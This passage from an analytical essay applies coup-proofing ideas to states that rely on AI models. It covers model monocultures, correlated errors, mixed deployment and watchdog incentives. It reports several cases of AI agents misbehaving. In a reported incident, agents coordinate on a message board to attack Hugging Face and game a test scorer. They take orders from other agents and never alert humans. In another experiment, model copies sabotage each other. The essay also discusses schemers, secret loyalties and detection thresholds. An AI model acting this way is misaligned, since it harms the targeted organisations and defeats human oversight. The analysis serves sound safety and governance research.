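A plotter who uses this method cannot rehearse the seizure of a real capital, so he cannot be sure the copies of the model will do what he intended. If the ministries hold their own copies, the evidence is also on computers he doesn't control, where an investigator may find it.

*The update channel* is a danger even if the model is sound today, because a supplier may be able to send new weights to every institution or change the standing instructions that every copy receives. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can also cut off a single customer. That power helps against AI systems acting for themselves, but a faction that controlled the supplier could use it to disable the presidential guard's systems on the day of a coup. A guard that keeps its own copy and delays updates avoids this, but the copy retains whatever dispositions it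 already has.

*Parallel decisions* can happen without a traitor or a bad update, because two copies of a model that receive the same report tend to draw the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several tests of this with the company's Claude models, run as agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In one, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate working copies of the code the same name. In another, agents that were free to choose any subject for a short story gave it the same title in several runs.

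Agents can also coordinate through public signals. When Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods with identical wholesale prices, those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Those without one still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The officers in Singh's account have to guess what the others will do, but a copy of a model can judge what other copies will do from what it would do itself. One announcement on television might therefore be enough to bring every copy to the same side.

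Copies of one model that all take the same side may not take the plotters' side, and they can act alike without cooperating. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed at once. When agents had to share a narrow channel for submitting jobs and could not coordinate, they sent 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117. Copies in several ministries could block an office in the same way if they all tried to raise the alarm through it. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, because their tasks and histories will differ.

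### Why one model is unlike a workforce with a few spies

Security in a large organisation usually depends on most people being honest. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, has argued that this assumption fails for AI. In an interview quoted in *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, an online essay that favours using several models, he guesses that fewer than 1 percent of Google's employees are spies. He says that, by contrast, probably either all instances of a particular model are scheming or none are.

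Suppose a government has 1,000 sensitive posts, and any person or AI model that fills them has a 1 percent chance of being disloyal. If people fill the posts and become disloyal independently, about ten of them will be disloyal, and at least one almost certainly will be. But some 990 others might notice a plot or refuse to help. If one model fills all the posts, there is a 99 percent chance that no instance is disloyal and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 are. The average number of traitors is ten either way. The government with one model is much less likely to suffer a leak, since a leak takes only one traitor, but it is far more likely to have nobody left to resist a coup.

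Two-person rules and overlapping security agencies offer little help in that 1 percent case, because they depend on at least one of the people or agencies being honest. In the common-cause formula, this is the case where nearly all the failures share a cause.

Using the same model in every institution does help investigators, however. If they catch one copy scheming, that is strong evidence against every other copy, whereas a spy's colleagues may be innocent. A spy who confesses also reveals only what he knows, but investigators can study the copy at leisure to learn how the rest are likely to behave.

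Shlegeris had reason to say "probably". Two instances with the same weights may have different instructions, work from different records and answer to different people, so a disposition they share can show in only one of them. A government that caught a few copies misbehaving might wrongly conclude that the others were sound.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to one internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’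 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Each agent in the test had to break into a program through one specified flaw, working alone. From July 7, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible by mistake. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found a place where they could leave messages for other agents. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

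The agents mostly wanted to pass the test. They had read a paper about it and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They hoped data held by Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not running that check. Within hours of opening the board, the agents had worked out answers that would have earned a perfect score. Hundreds of copies shared the mistaken belief that their methods would be checked, and four days of discussion did not correct it.

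METR used an AI classifier to label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 21 as wanting to help other agents, and 25 as having an assignment from another agent. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the labels in detail. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents sought power over Hugging Face for its own sake.

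The agents' behaviour in this incident probably came from their training, because it returned soon after OpenAI had interrupted it. Similar activity by agents had caused an outage on July 4. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the affected system, which erased the messages stored there. Agents launched after that were leaving each other messages again within a day, and they could not have learned to do so from messages on the old system. The agent that opened the main message board on July 8 did not know that others had opened one five hours earlier. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traces the behaviour back more than two months and calls the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

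### How the attack spread

Early on July 11, when one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, about a fifth of the agents on the board were working on the attack. Within hours, more than 90 percent were. METR quotes the reasoning of one agent that had recognised the attack was outside its task: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Like army officers in a coup, the agents looked at what their peers were doing, but they showed little sign of an officer's worry about picking the losing side.

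Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work in isolation, so command was formally as separate as it could be, but agents took orders from one another. One agent coordinated hundreds of others for several days and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nobody had given it authority. Its standing came from a large remaining budget and from notes an earlier agent had passed on.

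Human guards who resist a coup mostly fear for their own future, but the agents on the board often put the group ahead of themselves. Several ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others. "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective," one reasoned, although it later tried to delay. A coup plotter can't rely on such devotion from soldiers, and a ruler couldn't break it by threatening dismissal.

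The agents' coordination was far from perfect, though. Some ignored others' requests to wait, and one gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent. They had not found a general way to fool the scorer by July 13, when METR's study period ended.

OpenAI's staff were slow to learn of the attack, even though they were running the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

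Hugging Face cut off the intruders on July 13, but the attack had already faded because a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment early on July 12. METR could not find out why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face had its own command and strong reasons to resist, like Nigeria's air force in Benin, but it did not respond until two days after the main break-in.

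### The agents that stayed out

About 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never used the board. If OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5 percent of them. One could read this as evidence that copies of a model don't all act alike.

But most of those agents never had the choice of whether to join. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them joined. So no more than about 50 of the 500 had been there that long and didn't join. Most of the others had probably finished before the attack started or arrived after it had faded.

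The agents' circumstances clearly affected who took part. Those that found the board had usually received an impossible task, and an agent that could solve its task honestly had less reason to look for help. The choice of model may have mattered too. About 95 percent of the attackers were instances of the internal research model, and almost all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. Sol accounted for about 10 percent of the transcripts METR received from agents on the board but only about 5 percent of the attackers. This is weak evidence that Sol joined less readily, because its agents may have run at different times or with smaller budgets.

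A few agents objected. METR describes one that recognised the activity as malicious and took no part in it. Another refrained from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen credentials. A third asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to his data. A fourth vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the third agent obeyed. So an objection could change what a copy did, at least on a small point.

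No agent tried to alert a human. METR's search found three to six that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. Some instead reported their concerns to the other agents on the message board.

For a state facing a coup, this is the most worrying finding, since units that stand aside usually help the plotters. A police force whose AI systems stayed out of the plot and carried on with their normal work would not obstruct it. The tens of thousands of uninvolved agents are evidence that isolation and a feasible task can keep a copy from joining a plot, but not that the copy would resist one.

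### What the incident cannot show

Nobody in the incident was trying to take over a state. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack and had switched off some of the safeguards it uses with the public. It says in its technical report that its product guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The main model was a research system that OpenAI did not intend to release. An agent that breaks rules to pass a hacking test may still refuse to help arrest a prime minister, where the harm is much more obvious.

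The agents also had the same employer and nearly the same goal. None of them had instructions to protect Hugging Face or to watch the others, so the incident did not test whether a copy assigned to guard something would fight a copy trying to take it.

The incident also did not test scheming in the full sense. The agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks, but they reasoned only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. A model deliberately preparing to seize power would presumably avoid posting tens of thousands of messages where investigators could later read them. The incident therefore shows how easily copies can start acting together when no one has planned it, but it provides little evidence of how well they could keep a secret.

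OpenAI also decided which questions the outside investigators could pursue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the investigators' analysis covered only July 7 to 13. Its scope did not include whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

### Copies with opposing orders

Anthropic ran an experiment that comes closer to a counterweight. It asked three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The instances soon concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

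So instances with the same weights will fight one another when their orders conflict. An army's copy and a guard's copy might do the same if the guard's copy had clear instructions to protect the elected government. Its role and instructions could then give it a reason to resist, as fear for his future does for a human guard.

The outcome of the fights depended heavily on the model. In most of the 120 runs with two older models, either one instance locked the others out or the fight had not ended after four hours. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one side had won by force. In many of the truces, the instances explained their conflicting orders to each other, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in.

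A truce is a good result when two teams have received contradictory instructions by mistake, but during a coup the plotters win if the guard's copy agrees to stand down while everyone waits for a human. The request for a human is more useful, as long as it reaches someone outside the plot. It also shows that copies can turn to people in some settings, although none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

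The orders in this experiment came from outside and stayed fixed. A secret loyalty would override the guard's written instructions, and whoever controlled the update channel could rewrite them. Different roles are therefore a fair defence against parallel decisions, but a poor one against secret loyalties or control of the update channel.

### Auditors that use the model they audit

The state auditors in the example have a harder problem than the guard, because they have to recognise wrongdoing that looks reasonable to the model they work with. METR's investigators were in the same position. They had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so they gave much of the reading to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

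METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The Sol instance that reviewed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second instance to review it, that instance suggested the first might have made the behaviour sound too alarming, since the other agents had approved it. The investigators saw no sign that either instance was lying but could not rule out that Sol had misled them elsewhere.

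They caught this error because people read the underlying material. An audit office that received only the two reviews would have seen that they agreed. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that agreement among copies looks like independent confirmation when it may only reflect a shared blind spot.

A copy that spots the problem may also fail to persuade the rest. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were scattered among individual members. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while other models did so between 17 and 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Similarly, if only the auditor's copy had seen the payments to a disloyal regiment, it could fail to convince three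 other copies.

### How few suppliers there are

Governments can avoid relying on a single model only if they can buy others. *The Case for Mixed Deployment* names five developers whose models an organisation might combine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Other developers exist, but a defence ministry may not trust a foreign one with its secrets and may find the weaker models inadequate.

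Suppose four institutions each pick a supplier at random from equally popular ones. The table gives the chances that they share a supplier.

| Suppliers | Army and guard share one | At least two of the four share one | All four share one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 33% | 100% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 20% | 81% | 0.8% |

With a few suppliers, all four institutions are unlikely to use the same one. But plotters may need only the army's model and the guard's, and even with five suppliers, there is a one-in-five chance that both come from the same one.

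Real markets are also lopsided. The formula that Pilster and Böhmelt's index uses to count a state's effective armed forces can also count suppliers. If five companies had shares of 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent (invented figures), the result would be 2.4, or little more choice than two equal companies would offer. The army and the guard would share a supplier about 41 percent of the time. Institutions in one government are even more likely to share a supplier, because they often buy through the same office and follow the same security rules.

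A government can reduce these odds by forbidding the guard to use the army's supplier. To enforce the rule, officials would have to check which model each product uses, because a defence contractor's planning tool and a police records service may come from unrelated companies and still use the same model.

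## Several AI models instead of one

A rule that bars the presidential guard from using the army's AI supplier protects a state only if the two suppliers' models fail on different occasions. Researchers have mostly measured this with exam questions and forecasts, because they can check which answers were wrong. They look for correlated errors, which different systems make on the same cases more often than expected by chance.

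### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two good models agree most of the time simply by answering correctly.

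On the first leaderboard, every question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree one time in three. The average pair agreed 60 percent of the time. On the second, most questions had ten options, and the average pair agreed 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent for random choice.

Random choice is a low baseline for this kind of agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Students who had never met would probably also choose the same wrong answer more than one time in three. But if two ministries rely on different models to catch each other's mistakes, shared errors are a problem whether they come from the models or the question.

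*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 small models that estimated numerical quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. Repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.906. If *n* estimates have errors with correlation *r*, averaging them removes as much random error as averaging

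*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. Thirty estimates from different models would therefore be worth 1.65 independent ones, and thirty from a single model about 1.1. Changing models helps, but much less than the number of models suggests.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro calculated each forecast's error by subtracting the known outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs. The average correlation hardly changed when Spiro dropped 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula above, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

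These correlations are partly a product of the method, because both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any insight or prejudice about a particular event. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared flaw. All three models are now old.

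### Cases that every model gets wrong

If a plotter needs the army's, the guard's and the police's models to fail together, knowing how often each pair fails together is not enough to work out how often all three do. Suppose each model is wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if they were independent. All three might still be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never.

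*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. Statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted a little over 2 percent. The count is small, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. Still, the result suggests that pairwise correlations understate the risk of every model failing together. Plotters would also search for problems that defeat every model, rather than encounter them at random as in a test.

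A majority vote hides some of the disagreement among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, so the vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 percent. A state would therefore gain more from several models if officials investigated lone dissents than if they followed the majority, though they would also have to investigate many false alarms.

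AI models that write software also often fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson's students did. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent. That gain was 44 percent of what independent failures would have given, and it was below 30 percent when one model wrote all five programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request, so giving one model several sets of instructions is a poor substitute for using a second model.

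### Why rival companies' models resemble each other

Spiro suggests but does not test three causes for the shared errors: companies train their models on much of the same public text, adjust them with similar kinds of human feedback, and use similar architectures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that companies may build on a common base model or train one model to imitate another, and that they test their models on the same questions.

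Some of the errors may come from people. Spiro found that the models' bias across five subject areas closely matched the bias of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared. Five areas are too few to establish much. But if models learned these errors from human writing, an official who checks a model's work may be prone to the same errors.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show mathematically how different models can make the same error when they learn from the same data. Suppose an unusual case makes up one in a thousand of all cases, and several models learn from the same thousand examples. There is a 37 percent chance that the examples do not include the unusual case, and then every model may get it wrong. Training more models on those examples does not help, but five times as many independent examples would reduce the chance to 0.7 percent. Cohen and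 colleagues contrast this with errors that arise by chance during training, which retraining on the same data can reduce. Their proof concerns simple yes-or-no classifiers rather than language models, but it gives a reason to worry that models from every supplier could miss a kind of coup that is absent from the public record.

Company names are a weak guide to independence, so a ministry that checked only the suppliers' names could buy two nearly identical models. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. In one of Chen's tests, the error correlation was 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 between families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference. Kim and colleagues also found that one model from Google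 and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide in the texts that models write. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then used a compression program to compare the answers. If two texts share patterns, the program needs less space to store them together. Writing *C* for compressed size, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

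[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

If each text compresses to 600 bytes and the two together compress to 1,000, the distance is 400/600, or 0.67. Two identical texts would have a distance near 0. Tieman and Markou also shuffled the bytes of each text to estimate how much of the distance came from the mix of characters alone, and removed that part.

Tieman and Markou then compared all 703 pairs of models on ten other sets of questions. Pairs with more distinct writing gave the same wrong answers less often, even after controlling for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95 percent interval from −0.309 to −0.122, and it was negative on all ten sets. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, correlated failure was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most distinct, 48 percent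 lower. Similarity of meaning by itself made almost no difference.

A correlation of −0.216 accounts for less than 5 percent of the remaining variation between pairs, so the measure predicts little about any particular pair. The result also depends on the shuffling step, because the raw distance had a slightly positive correlation. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distinct models makes a larger system more reliable. A government could use their method to avoid near-duplicates, but even the most distinct pairs failed together more often than they would by chance. The government would also have to repeat the comparison whenever a supplier updated its model, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends.

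### Shared mistakes and shared disloyalty

These measurements are indirect evidence about disloyalty. Wrong answers to law questions reflect a lack of knowledge or skill, and a scheming model could answer every question correctly while waiting for an opportunity to act. None of the figures above measures the chance that two companies' models would both join a takeover.

Whatever causes different models to make the same mistakes could also give them the same aims. If a common training method led one company's model to scheme, rival models trained the same way might scheme too. Rival models are less likely to share a secret loyalty, because someone who plants one at one company usually has no access to another's training. The loyalty could still spread if a second company trained its model on the first model's output. Buying from several suppliers is therefore probably a better defence against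 secret loyalties than against scheming that arises from ordinary training.

### When a mixture lowers the risk

*The Case for Mixed Deployment* asks whether a loyal minority of models could prevent a disaster, or a disloyal minority could cause one. A later version of the argument turns this into a formula with four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the training process common to all the models yields schemers.
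- *e* is the chance that a given model departs from that common result, in either direction.
- *c* is the chance of catastrophe if every model schemes.
- *h* sets how steeply the danger rises with the share of models that scheme. If that share is *x*, the chance of catastrophe is *cx*^*h*.

With many models, the total risk is

*pc*(1 − *e*)^*h* + (1 − *p*)*ce*^*h*.

The first term covers the case where the common process produces schemers, so a share 1 − *e* of the models scheme. The second term covers the case where the process produces loyal models, but a share *e* scheme anyway. The table uses invented values of 0.3 for *p* and 1 for *c*.

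| *e* | Risk if *h* = 3 | Risk if *h* = 1 | Risk if *h* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (identical models) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

When *h* is 3, a few schemers can do little, and most of the danger comes from nearly all the models scheming. Variety makes that less likely, so it cuts the risk by almost half when *e* is 0.2. When *h* is 0.5, even a few schemers are very dangerous. Variety then nearly doubles the risk, because at least one model is almost certain to be scheming.

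With few suppliers, the benefit is smaller than the table suggests. The formula assumes so many models that the share of schemers is always exactly *e* or 1 − *e*, but with only five models, all of them could be disloyal by chance. At *h* = 3 and *e* = 0.2, the risk is about 0.20 with five models and about 0.26 with two, compared with 0.16 under the formula.

The argument's claim that variety always increases the risk when *h* is below 1 is true if *p* is below one half, but not in general. If *p* is 0.9 and *h* is 0.5, the risk is 0.90 with identical models and about 0.85 with an *e* of 0.2. The risk falls because, when the common process will probably produce schemers, models that depart from it are more likely to be loyal.

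The middle column shows a questionable assumption in the formula. When *h* is 1, only the average share of schemers matters, and variety raises that share from 30 to 38 percent because, in the formula, loyal models turn disloyal as often as disloyal models turn loyal. A government that buys from a second, equally trustworthy company has no reason to expect a higher average. The formula therefore probably overstates the harm of variety in this case, but its distinction between the two kinds of danger still holds.

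*The Case for Mixed Deployment* lists ways a loyal minority could prevent harm. A loyal model could warn people of a plot, point out a hidden flaw in a program or save records before the schemers delete them. In a state, a loyal minority might stop harms such as a seizure of several ministries at once, a long conspiracy that depends on secrecy, or a false report that every agency has to confirm.

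The essay also lists harms that a disloyal minority could cause alone. One model could leak secrets, copy its weights to outside computers, blackmail an official or plant a weakness in important software. It could also corrupt the data used to train later models, or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Each added model is therefore another possible traitor, like each added guard in Sagan's nuclear example.

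Using a variety of models can make a coup harder or easier. A coup needs many units to cooperate or do nothing, which favours variety, but a small force can win if the rest stand aside. A loyal model in the finance ministry does not stop a coup if it just keeps processing invoices. So *h* depends partly on what the state allows one model to do. If a single model can shut down the capital's communications, *h* is low for that danger, and adding suppliers increases the risk. If the shutdown also needs approval from an institution that uses a different model, *h* is higher. Such rules reduce the risk at any level of variety, so a government should adopt them before it adds suppliers.

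Using several types of model doesn't help if all of them are disloyal. *The Case for Mixed Deployment* gives an example in which an operator can choose among ten types. There is a 20 percent chance that all ten scheme and a 20 percent chance that none do. In the remaining 60 percent of cases, the most trusted type schemes with probability 10 percent and each of the others with probability 20 percent. Using only the most trusted type gives a 26 percent risk of catastrophe. If the danger rises with the fifth power of the share of models that are scheming, the best mixture lowers the risk to about 20 percent, nearly all of which comes from the case in which every type schemes.

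In both the formula and the example, a schemer is equally dangerous whichever company it comes from. Schemers with different aims might obstruct each other, which would make a mixture safer than calculated, though they could also collude.

### Assigning models at random

*The Case for Mixed Deployment* recommends choosing the model for each new task at random from those of several suppliers, which is the nearest equivalent to Saddam Hussein's rotation of officers. Neither a model nor a plotter who had given it a secret loyalty could then count on that model being assigned a particular task.

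Suppose a government has five suppliers and each month draws two different ones at random, one for the army and one for the guard. If a plotter has corrupted two of the five, there is a one-in-ten chance in any month that they serve both forces. He would wait ten months on average, which gives investigators time to discover him. If the assignments were permanent, he could find out which two suppliers to corrupt and then act whenever he chose. The government must never draw the same supplier for both forces, or corrupting one company would sometimes be enough.

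Random assignment does more harm than good in a post where one model could cause a disaster alone. If one of five suppliers is corrupt and the government picks a supplier at random every month, the corrupt supplier has a 93 percent chance of holding the post at least once within a year. With a permanent assignment, that chance would be 20 percent if the government could not tell the suppliers apart, and lower if it had good reason to trust one of them. For such a post, the government should choose the most trustworthy model and keep it there.

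Rotation would probably be less disruptive with AI models than it was in the Iraqi army, because a model does not need months to earn its colleagues' trust. But a new model still needs records of the work so far, and those may contain messages from a disloyal predecessor. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent gained authority over others partly through notes it had inherited. People would have to control what one model can leave for the next. The officials who run the draw would also need supervision, since anyone who can rig it can choose which model guards the president.

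### The cost of using weaker models

A government that wants several suppliers will have to use some models that are not the best available. In the study of Colombian law, the best model scored 90.5 percent, while a vote of all 15 models scored 84.3 percent. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the best single one on tasks where people can check the answers. The difficulty was knowing which model to trust on a given question, and four automatic methods for choosing one captured almost none of the possible gain.

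Kim and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulated job market where employers used AI models to rank applicants. The employers collectively hired the best candidates when each used a recent model from one of five companies. They did worse with models picked at random from a larger set, although those models' errors were less alike. Hiring was worst when every employer used the same model. This suggests that a government should spread its purchases among a few strong models rather than seek as much variety as possible.

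In Kim and colleagues' data, more accurate models were less independent of each other, making more similar errors even when they came from different companies. If this continues, buyers will have to give up more performance to get the same independence.

Training each model from the start could be prohibitively expensive. The cheapest way to get variety is to take one base model and finish its training in several ways, so *The Case for Mixed Deployment* favours differences introduced late in training. The resulting models still share everything the base model learned earlier, including any flaw or hidden loyalty that later training does not remove.

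Giving one force a weaker model is riskiest when that force is the guard. The parallel forces Quinlivan describes could be weaker than the army and still protect the regime from a coup. A guard with a weaker model may not be able to do the same, because an army model that is much better at hacking might shut down the guard's systems before the guard can respond. Before accepting a weaker model for the guard, the government should test whether the guard can keep operating while the army's model attacks it.

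## AI systems set to report on one another

Buying models from several suppliers makes it more likely that at least one is loyal, but a loyal model is little help if it carries on with its own work while another seizes control. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewarding AI systems for reporting each other, and calls this coup-proofing. The paper assesses it as one of the arguments a developer could use in a safety case, a structured argument, presented before an AI system is deployed, that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

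### An AI police force

In one version of the proposal, AI systems called workers do the ordinary work, and others called watchdogs look for dangerous behaviour by workers or other watchdogs. A watchdog is rewarded if it convinces human evaluators that its accusation is true, and punished if the accusation is invalid or unjustified. Saudi Arabia's rival security agencies had a similar incentive to report each other.

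A watchdog may also do ordinary work. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with "shadow" agents, which only observe and earn rewards only for detecting collusion. A shadow agent has less to gain from the workers' collusion, but the workers have less reason to tell it anything.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose that behaving well is worth *D* to an AI system, a successful takeover is worth *S*, and being caught first is worth *C*. If the chance of being caught is *P*, an attempt is worth *S* with probability 1 − *P* and *C* with probability *P*. A system that maximises its expected payoff therefore behaves well if

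*D* > (1 − *P*) × *S* + *P* × *C*.

Rearranging this gives the chance of detection needed to deter it:

*P* > (*S* − *D*) / (*S* − *C*).

In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a developer trains a system to care only about its next reward, a number between 0 and 1. The system receives 0.9 by default, up to 1 for completing its task, and 0 if someone catches it attempting a catastrophe. A successful catastrophe can't be worth more than 1 to the system, so deterrence requires *P*, the probability of being caught, to be above (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0), or 0.1.

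The threshold is this low because the developer has capped the prize. But a system that wants to change the world dramatically may value success far more than any reward for good behaviour. The table keeps *D* at 0.9 and uses invented values for the prize and the punishment.

| Value of success | Detection needed if being caught is worth 0 | Detection needed if being caught is worth −10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
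| 1 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 91% | 46% |
| 100 | 99.1% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

A harsher punishment helps, but a large enough prize still pushes the required chance towards 1. Developers may also have no punishment worse than shutting a system down. They could instead raise *D*, for instance by promising a system that it will control a large server after some years of good work. Clymer and colleagues point out that such rewards also make it easier for the system to do harm.

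The value of good behaviour can also fall without anyone intending it. If a system in the capped example expects its operators to replace it next month and so puts *D* at only 0.1, the required chance of detection rises from 10 to 90 percent. An army officer who expects to lose his post has a similar reason to attempt a coup even at worse odds.

All this assumes that the system weighs its options roughly according to the formula. Clymer and colleagues think this is a reasonable model of the most dangerous systems, which would pursue bad outcomes intelligently. But developers also need to know what a particular system values, and a scheming system has reason to mislead them about that.

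### Proving an accusation

Suppose the watchdog receives a reward *R* if evaluators accept its report and a penalty *F* if they reject it. It gains on average by reporting only when the chance of acceptance is above *F*/(*R* + *F*). If the reward and penalty are equal, it should report when it has a better than even chance of convincing the evaluators. If the penalty is nine times the reward, that chance must be above 90 percent. Raising the penalty therefore reduces false alarms but also suppresses sound suspicions that are hard to prove.

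Evaluators also have to decide quickly whether a report is true. In the deterrence formula, a system counts as caught only if people catch it before it succeeds, because nobody may be left to punish it afterwards. METR's investigators took days to review the Hugging Face attack, which was already over. Acting on an unproven report would be faster, but it would let a disloyal watchdog disable the presidential guard's systems with a false accusation.

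*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar scheme in a simulation with ten agents that competed for tasks. Each agent paid a deposit of 1,000 and earned 100 per task. Between two and five agents colluded, for example by blocking the others' way. A reporter also staked 1,000, which it lost if the manager rejected its report. If the manager accepted it, the reporter received a reward and the colluders lost their deposits.

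Across 1,000 runs of each arrangement, the honest reporter earned more than any other agent. When two agents colluded to block the others, the share of tasks completed fell from 70.5 to 62.3 percent, and reporting restored it. Another kind of collusion slightly raised the number of completed tasks at the other agents' expense, so a manager who looked only at output would have missed it.

False reporters ended with about 6,000, compared with 7,000 for honest agents. The difference equals the deposit they lost, so this result mostly follows from the rules of the simulation. The experimenters also appear to have fixed the number of reporters in advance. The runs therefore show how much an agent would earn by reporting, but not whether a model would choose to report.

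Two of the scheme's rules would work badly against a takeover. The manager verifies a report by waiting to see whether the accused do what the reporter predicted, which is dangerous if the predicted act is seizing the capital. The second rule is that reporters earn nothing once the damage has begun. This stops an agent from profiting from a plot and then profiting again by exposing it, but it also removes the incentive to give a late warning, which could still help a guard that hasn't heard of the attempt.

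Liu and colleagues assume an honest manager, because a dishonest one could corrupt the system without any help from the agents. But in a self-coup, the manager may be the plotter. A president who receives every watchdog's report and sets every reward could use the watchdogs to find the AI systems that oppose him. The watchdogs would need to report to a body he can't dismiss, such as a court or a legislative committee.

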